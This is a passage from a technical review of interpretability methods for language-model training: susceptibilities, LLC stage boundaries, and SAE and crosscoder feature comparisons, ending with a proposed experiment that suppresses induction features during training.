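The PCA received no information about which heads form the induction circuit, so this is a much better result than a single LLC could give. The researchers still needed prior knowledge to name the structures. They had defined six token patterns in advance, such as word endings and induction patterns, and counted how often each occurred among the tokens with the most extreme values. They recognised the induction circuit because earlier studies had already identified its heads.

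### Mapping tokens over training

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows these lists of susceptibilities over training. It treats each token in context as a point in 16-dimensional space and draws the points on a flat map using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The maps come from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, close to the ends of stages LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. The tokens are coloured by eight patterns, much like those in the previous list but with numbers and formatting added.

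At every checkpoint the cloud of points is long and thin, because one component accounts for most of the variance (98.8% at step 900 and 95.2% at the end). Tokens that most heads suppress are at one end, and tokens that most heads express are at the other. The colours are mixed at step 900, but during LM2 and LM3 word beginnings and word endings move towards opposite ends.

The cloud thickens as the induction circuit forms. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, induction patterns move to one side and word endings to the other. The second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. This agrees with earlier evidence that the induction heads formed in LM4, so the map recovers a known result.

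Unexpectedly, a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens sticks out of the cloud, which the study calls the spacing fin. The susceptibilities of these tokens start to change around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 some of them have formed a separate cluster, which later rejoins the main cloud. Tokens closer to the fin's outer edge follow longer runs of spaces, in some cases hundreds of them. The study therefore suggests that the model learned to tell spaces apart by counting how many came before.

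Hoogland and colleagues didn't test for anything of this kind, so the map revealed a candidate structure that the original stage names don't reflect. It started to form soon after the boundary at step 900. The fin also joined the far end of the cloud sometime between step 17,500 and the end of training, which is another change within LM5.

The findings about the fin have limits. UMAP distorts distances, although the separate cluster persisted when the researchers nearly tripled the number of neighbours used to draw the map. The model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, often treats spaces as separate tokens, so a model with another tokeniser might not need such a structure. The study doesn't fully explain how the model counts spaces. The fin also doesn't obviously depend on a few particular heads, which makes it harder to analyse than an induction circuit.

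### Comparing susceptibility clusters with SAE features

*Towards Spectroscopy* groups tokens without using patterns defined in advance. It links each of 780,000 tokens in context to those with the most similar susceptibilities, then searches for groups with many links inside and few to tokens outside. This produced the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, about half of which match an SAE feature in Pythia-70M.

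The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those that mark italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are also separate. One cluster contains different words, "will", "must", "should" and "would", when they come after a subject. The study's explanation is that tokens cluster together when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned those reasons. A pattern that the model hasn't learned should produce almost no response, so a cluster would emerge in training only as the model learned its pattern.

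To test whether the loss landscape contributes anything, the study also repeated the analysis with random noise around the trained weights, ignoring the loss when choosing the samples. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510 and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The landscape therefore seems to provide information, although random noise alone still revealed many clusters.

To match SAE features to clusters, the researchers took up to 30 passages from each cluster and compared a feature's activity on the target token with its activity on the surrounding tokens, up to 60 in all. The feature counted as unusually active if its activity on the target was roughly in the top tenth and above a small minimum. It matched the cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the passages. One feature was unusually active on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False"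 answers to mathematics problems, but on only 0.2% of tokens from other clusters. Nearly all the matched features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

The match rate of 50.8% is hard to interpret, and the study includes a warning against reading too much into it. Several SAE features are usually active on the same token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster, so an exact correspondence was unlikely. Having 98,304 features to choose from (32,768 in each of three layers) also makes a match easier to find. Some clusters consist of a single token used in many contexts, and a feature that only detects that token would match such a cluster. The rate would be more informative if it covered only clusters that separate different uses of the same token.

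The comparison also runs only from clusters to features. Even if every matched cluster had its own feature, the matches would involve 259 of the 98,304 SAE features, or under 0.3%, so most features have no known counterpart among the clusters. Some may be useless, and others may represent patterns too rare or subtle to form a cluster.

The two methods do sometimes give similar results for larger structures. *Towards Spectroscopy* found a series of clusters for the parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket through the tag's name to the closing tag. A 2023 study of SAE features by Bricken and colleagues had found a very similar series.

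### Larger models

Susceptibilities become harder to use as models grow. When *Towards Spectroscopy* repeated the search in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it found only 241 to 358 clusters in each. The patterns hadn't disappeared, since the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed grouped in the larger models. The paper suggests that sampling gets harder with more weights, and that larger models respond to so many patterns that the clusters become hard to tell apart. It proposes applying dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, to the susceptibilities.

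Computation is another obstacle to tracking a whole training run. Analyzing a single checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model took up to 200 GPU-days (40 GPUs for up to five days). At that rate, analyzing the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used for their crosscoders could take up to 6,400 GPU-days. Analyzing only a few checkpoints around each stage boundary would be far more practical.

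Newer work covers larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, as part of work on removing biases from reward models, which score other models' answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also concerns models of this size. Moving from one finished model to a series of checkpoints is a separate problem, because sampler settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

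### Where the labels come from

The measures differ mainly in what they give a researcher to look at:

| Measure | Values per checkpoint | What it points to | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | One | A time in training | Separate tests of abilities and structures |
| Weight-refined LLC | One per component | A component | Attention patterns; removing the component |
| Data-refined LLC | One per component and dataset | A component and a kind of text | The researcher's choice of data |
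| Susceptibilities | One per component and token | Groups of tokens, and the components that respond to them | Reading the tokens in each group |
| SAE or crosscoder features | One per feature and token | Groups of tokens, and a direction in the activations | Reading the tokens on which a feature is most active |

SAE features also need labels, and *Towards Spectroscopy* labeled its clusters in much the same way, from passages of text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and people reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fit more than 90% of their tokens. The argument that a landscape measure can't name a structure therefore applies fully to the LLC, but susceptibilities share this limitation with SAEs.

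SAE features often change with the training seed, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) also notes, so they aren't a fixed standard for judging the landscape methods either. A cluster that matches no SAE feature could be a real pattern that this particular SAE missed. Susceptibilities depend on sampler settings, whose effects Baker and colleagues describe as poorly understood.

Each SAE feature comes with a direction in the activations, which researchers can strengthen or remove to check whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's label implies. A susceptibility cluster has no such direction, but researchers can test its label by changing the training data. For example, if the spacing fin reflects counting, a model trained on text without long runs of spaces shouldn't develop it. *Towards Spectroscopy* also suggests using susceptibilities to find which changes to the data would produce a chosen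 change in the model.

Even a well-tested label does not explain the mechanism. For example, an SAE feature that was active only after long runs of spaces would support the idea that the model distinguishes these runs, and its direction would give researchers a place to start. They would still have to work out how the attention heads count the spaces.

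## Using feature differences to explain a stage boundary

A stage boundary in the LLC curve marks only when in training a model changed. To explain the change, researchers need to compare the model's features before and after the boundary, then show that the differences affect its predictions. Nobody appears to have done this at an LLC boundary, so the procedure below is a proposal that combines steps from several studies.

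### The procedure

The example is the boundary at step 8,500 in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, when the LLC stops falling and the induction heads begin to form.

1. Choose a checkpoint at the boundary and one on either side. The LLC changes fastest between boundaries, so the outer two should come from the middle of the neighbouring stages, here about steps 7,400 and 12,000. As a control, choose three more with the same relative spacing from a stretch without a boundary, such as steps 25,000, 29,000 and 41,000.
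2. Train a crosscoder on each set of three, with at least two seeds, and check how well it rebuilds each checkpoint's activations.
3. Add up each feature's decoder norms at the two outer checkpoints. If the later norm is more than 70% of the sum, count the feature as born. If it is less than 30%, count it as lost, and otherwise as kept.
4. Label the features from the passages on which they are most active. The labeller shouldn't know which of the three lists a feature is on.
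5. Measure how much each feature contributes to the predictions that changed, including the features that nobody could label.
6. Remove all the born features together at the later checkpoint and record how much the loss rises. Compare this with removing the same number of kept features that are active about as often.

Step 5 depends on knowing which predictions changed, and an LLC boundary doesn't show this. One solution is to find the tokens whose loss fell most between the outer checkpoints and use the log probability of the correct token as the measure. Ge and colleagues used that measure for induction. The tokens should come from one sample of text and the measurements from another, so that chance patterns in the first sample don't determine the result.

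Step 6 also shows roughly how complete the explanation is. If the loss fell by 0.20 between the outer checkpoints and removing the born features raises it by 0.15, those features may account for about three quarters of the improvement. This probably overstates their share, because later layers have adapted to the features and may fail badly without them.

### The relative indirect effect

The closest worked example is a study by Bayazit and colleagues, published in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They chose checkpoints by accuracy and activation similarity from three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. Training on a triplet took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

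Their task was subject–verb agreement. Given a beginning such as "The octopi", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each beginning x, they computed

m(x) = log p(wrong verb | x) − log p(correct verb | x)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the feature's activation is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, so m is −1.10. If removing a feature makes both probabilities 0.4, m rises to 0 and the IE is 1.10. A positive IE means the feature helps the model choose the right verb.

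The relative indirect effect (RelIE) compares the same feature across checkpoints. For checkpoint c in a triplet, it is

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

A feature with effects of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 has scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so it matters most at the middle checkpoint. A feature with effects a tenth as large would have the same scores, which makes them useful only for features with a sizeable effect. Because the scores use absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would look as if both checkpoints shared it.

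Removing thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each feature's actual activation and zero. They checked the estimates by individually removing the ten most important features for each task. RelIE had an average rank correlation with the ratio of the measured effects at two checkpoints of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, the ratio in step 3, the correlations were 0.787 and 0.843. The gap was largest for one agreement task between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where the correlation was 0.934 for RelIE and 0.316 for the relative decoder norm.

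The comparison somewhat favours RelIE, because the indirect effect was also used to select the ten features. The decoder norm did slightly better than RelIE in OLMo between 4 billion and 33 billion tokens. Still, a feature can be present without mattering to a given task, so a list of newly formed features needs a second measurement of their effect on the task.

### What changed in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

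The main Pythia triplet covers 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, which correspond to about step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training. These are some of the features that mattered most for agreement, with their relative indirect effects:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
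| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At 1 billion tokens, the model relied on particular words and word endings. By 4 billion it had features for whole classes of plural nouns, which fits the rise in accuracy over the same period. Accuracy then stayed level, but the important features kept changing. A preposition feature could plausibly help when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, although the table shows only that it affects the choice of verb, not how.

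Oddly, the "woman" feature mattered early and late but much less in between. The crosscoder may have merged two uses of the word, or another feature may have done the same job at 4 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues found other features with this pattern, which were generally harder to interpret.

The researchers labelled the features themselves, without seeing the relative indirect effects, and 20 of the 24 features in the full list for this triplet have a label. The crosscoder captured the later checkpoints less well. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. The final model must therefore use information that the crosscoder left out, and some of it may matter for agreement.

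OLMo developed similarly but more slowly, and kept more of its simple features, such as detectors for line breaks. In BLOOM, early features often worked in only one language. One detected main verbs in English, for instance, whereas a later feature detected relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" in several languages. The ten most important features for each language overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet, although performance was similar at both points. Replacing several narrow features with one broad feature is a kind of simplification. If something similar happens in a stage where the LLC falls, the lost features may explain more than the new ones.

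### Features that replace one another

Ge and colleagues tracked agreement through all 32 of their checkpoints, which shows more of the sequence than a triplet does. They took 1,000 sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" and paired each with a version that calls for the other verb form. A feature's attribution score is the difference in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by how strongly the model's preference for the correct verb depends on that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the preference, its score is 0.6. They measured this dependence by averaging the gradient over ten intermediate points, as in the previous study.

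In Pythia-160M, the features that contributed most emerged in this order:

- Feature 18341 responds to plural nouns, and feature 47045 mainly to plural subjects.
- Feature 68813 marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk".
- Features 50159 and 69636 mark the end of such a phrase, where the verb is due, and 69636 does so more accurately.

Features 68813, 50159 and 69636 were each the largest contributor at different points in training. If a stage boundary fell when the largest contributor changed, the crosscoder would list one feature as lost or weakened and another as born, even though the model's ability had not changed. Readers of such a list should therefore check whether a born feature and a lost one contribute to the same predictions.

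Averaging feature scores over training can hide these handovers. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their mean score over all checkpoints, which suits a study of the whole run. But a feature that scores 1 at two of 32 checkpoints and 0 at the rest has a mean of about 0.06, so it would rank below a feature with a constant score of 0.1. Ranking features by how much their scores change across a boundary is better for explaining that boundary.

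Removing the top few dozen of the crosscoder's 98,304 features destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Removing or keeping the same number of random features had far less effect. This held across checkpoints. The calculation keeps the crosscoder's reconstruction error as a separate term, so the features are removed from the model's actual activations rather than from an imperfect copy of them. Step 6 should do the same, or the loss from poor reconstruction could exceed the features' effect.

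The exception was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task requires. A set of born features can likewise be necessary for a new ability without being sufficient, so both tests are worth running.

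### Why features must be removed together

Removing features one at a time can badly underestimate their importance. Suppose two features each indicate that the subject is plural, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, because the model loses the ability that depends on them only when both are gone.

Stecher and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. They removed the 51 persistent (long-lived) features of Pythia-160M from four layers at once and compared the damage with that from removing two other groups of about the same size.

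| Features removed together | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that didn't persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features active about as often | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Removing features individually showed no clear difference in average damage between broad and narrow features. The joint test showed a difference of about 0.9 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) in the smaller model, whose final loss was about 2.9 nats.

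The case for persistence is weaker. In Pythia-160M, the 95% confidence intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad features overlap considerably (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). In the larger model the intervals are far apart, but removing narrow features did more damage than removing the broad ones that didn't persist. The paper also describes the removal in two ways, as setting activations to zero and as replacing them with their average. The two methods can give different results for features that are active most of the time.

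In an appendix, Stecher and colleagues split the 51 features by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with high or medium confidence raised the loss by 0.001. Removing the other 19, mostly detectors for broken characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide confidence interval (0.06 to 2.55). Explaining a stage boundary with only the well-labeled features could therefore give a readable explanation that accounts for almost none of the joint effect on loss.

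### Diagnosing disagreements

Sometimes a clear boundary appears without unusual feature births, or a burst of births occurs without a boundary. The table lists the likely causes and a check for each.

| Disagreement | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, no births | Features changed direction | Compare each feature's decoder directions across the boundary, then restore the old ones and measure the loss |
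| Boundary, no births | Attention patterns changed | Score every head on fixed texts before and after |
| Boundary, no births | Normalisation weights collapsed | Plot the size of every normalisation weight |
| Boundary, no births | The crosscoder covers the wrong layer | Estimate the refined LLC of each layer and train a crosscoder where it changes most |
| Births, no boundary | Many small additions | Estimate the LLC on text where the new features are active |
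| Births, no boundary | Opposite changes cancel | Count lost features too, and estimate the refined LLC of each component |
| Births, no boundary | The births are false | Look for a lost feature with a similar direction, and repeat with another seed |

In a crosscoder, a rotation like the one near step 1,000 in Pythia produces no births. Rotation alone doesn't have to change the LLC, because the model would compute the same thing if all the directions turned together and the later layers adjusted to match. Restoring the old directions helps show whether the later layers depend on the new ones. When Stecher and colleagues gave the persistent features in the final Pythia-160M model their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the features entirely. They used separately trained SAEs, so some of the difference in direction may come from the SAEs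 rather than the model. Repeating the test with a crosscoder would be cleaner.

An attention head can start using features that already exist, as the future induction heads did early in stage LM2, so a crosscoder on the first layer might show nothing new at that point. Feature dictionaries are also not designed to detect a collapse of normalisation weights like the one in the regression model.

Feature counts can depend heavily on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000. In layer 5, the count fell only from 952 to 772, and in layer 2 it rose. Held-out loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve would not have revealed the collapse, and neither would a crosscoder on a middle layer. Training the SAE on the final checkpoint for longer gave 38 active features instead of 37, which suggests that the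 layer itself had changed. A similar collapse in a larger model would be a good place to look for an LLC boundary.

In the opposite case, a burst may be too small to register in the LLC. Suppose 200 new features each lower the loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000, which lowers the average loss by 0.02 in total. The sampler settings of Hoogland and colleagues multiply the rise in loss by 21.7, so erasing all 200 features would add only about 0.43 to the LLC estimate, roughly a quarter of the small dip in stage LM3. On text containing only the relevant tokens, the same features would lower the loss by 1 nat, and their formation should be much easier to detect.

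Changes that cancel out are harder to recognise because the whole-model LLC curve can look flat. If some components' refined LLCs rise while others fall during the burst, cancellation is likely. The refined values don't add up to the whole model's LLC, so they can't prove that the changes cancel exactly.

### Interventions during training

Removing a feature from a finished checkpoint shows whether the model uses it there, but not whether the feature's formation caused the boundary. To test that, researchers have to prevent or delay that formation during training.

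Preventing a structure from forming can have an effect that removing it afterwards doesn't clearly show. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied how well a language model's word probabilities predict human reading times. The fit improves early in training, then stops improving or gets worse, and in most of their data it peaked at about the time specialised attention heads emerged. Removing individual heads with high induction scores from a trained Pythia-70M improved the fit to one set of reading times, but the relationship varied across models, checkpoints and datasets. Adding regularisation during training suppressed the formation of the heads and reduced the later decline in fit. The study measured reading times and not the loss landscape, so a stage boundary could have behaved differently.

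Suppressing one component may not be enough to test whether components of its kind cause a stage boundary. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows this in small transformers by fixing the attention pattern of one second-layer head throughout training. When the head acted as a perfect induction head from the start, the loss fell exponentially, without the usual plateau and sudden drop. When the head's induction strength was set to zero, the sudden drop still occurred because the network learned to use other second-layer heads. An experimenter who blocked only that head might have concluded that induction heads didn't matter.

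*Sudden Drops in the Loss* manipulated syntactic attention in masked language models during training and tracked the models' complexity. Complexity rose between the sudden changes that made up the drop in loss, then declined for the rest of training. Of these studies, this one comes closest to combining an intervention on a named structure with a measure of complexity, but it didn't use the LLC and focused mainly on the models' abilities.

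The most relevant intervention changes the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the susceptibility calculation in reverse. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dh is a small change in the weights given to different tokens, the resulting change in the model's structure is

dμ = χ dh

To obtain a desired change dμ, they choose the smallest change to the data that produces it:

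dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of division when a table has no exact inverse. The calculation simplifies when the target is a structure that χ already links to one pattern in the data. The answer is then to give that pattern more or less weight.

In a language model with 3 million parameters, the second principal component of the susceptibilities links the induction circuit to text with repeated patterns. Wang and Murfet gave tokens in these patterns more weight from the start of training, and the circuit formed earlier. Giving them less weight delayed or prevented the circuit. They also slowed the growth of the spacing fin, the group of spaces and line breaks that emerged in the earlier susceptibility maps. In addition, they deliberately produced a similar structure for delimiters.

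In another experiment, small transformers classified sequences of brackets. They could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by checking only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for a sequence such as ")(". Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other, and the share of models that learned each rule shifted. This is evidence that the LLC can help predict which solution training will reach, at least when the solutions fit the data equally well.

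These experiments show that changing the training data can shift when a known structure forms. The remaining step is to estimate the LLC throughout each altered run and check whether the stage boundary shifts with the structure.

### A proposed causal test

For the small language model, the named features would be the induction features from a crosscoder trained on an unaltered run. The test would branch training from the checkpoint at step 900, because the heads that later become induction heads start developing toward that role soon afterward. Branching at step 8,500 would be too late. All branches would use the same batches in the same order.

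Until step 20,000, the suppressed runs would multiply the loss by 0.5 or 0.1 on every token whose prediction depends on the named features. Those tokens would then return to full weight. A control run would reduce the loss by the same total amount on tokens that depend on other features, matched for how often they are active. Hoogland and colleagues' sampler would then estimate the LLC on ordinary text in every run, with identical settings. Researchers should also record the gradient norm, because the altered models are further from a minimum on ordinary text.

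If the induction features cause the changes in LM4, suppressing them should delay the LLC's rise after step 8,500, and stronger suppression should delay it more. The rise should then follow the features when the tokens return to full weight. The possible results would mean different things:

| Named features | LLC boundary | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Delayed by a similar factor, but not in the control run | Evidence that the features, or the text that teaches them, drive the boundary |
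| Delayed | Unchanged | The features aren't necessary for the boundary |
| Delayed | Delayed equally in the control run | The intervention slows training in general |
| Form at the usual time | Any result | The suppression failed, so the test says nothing about the features |

Researchers should train a new crosscoder on the altered runs before accepting any of these interpretations. The model might form the same feature in a different direction, or form a substitute, as it did when one attention head was blocked. A dictionary from the original run could miss either change.

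Even the most favourable result wouldn't rule out that the text affects the features and the landscape separately. A second intervention could keep the text unchanged and suppress the features directly, for example by penalising activations along their directions during training. This is difficult because features rotate, so the training program would have to keep finding the directions again. The penalty would also have to be excluded from the loss used to estimate the LLC. If both interventions delayed the features equally and the boundary equally, a separate effect of the text would be much less plausible.

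The data experiment needs a manageable amount of compute for a model of this size. Four versions (unaltered, two strengths of suppression and a control) with five seeds each make 20 runs. At about six hours per run, training would take about 120 GPU-hours, and the LLC estimates with fewer chains would take about 40 TPU-hours. The crosscoders should add only modest compute for such a small model.
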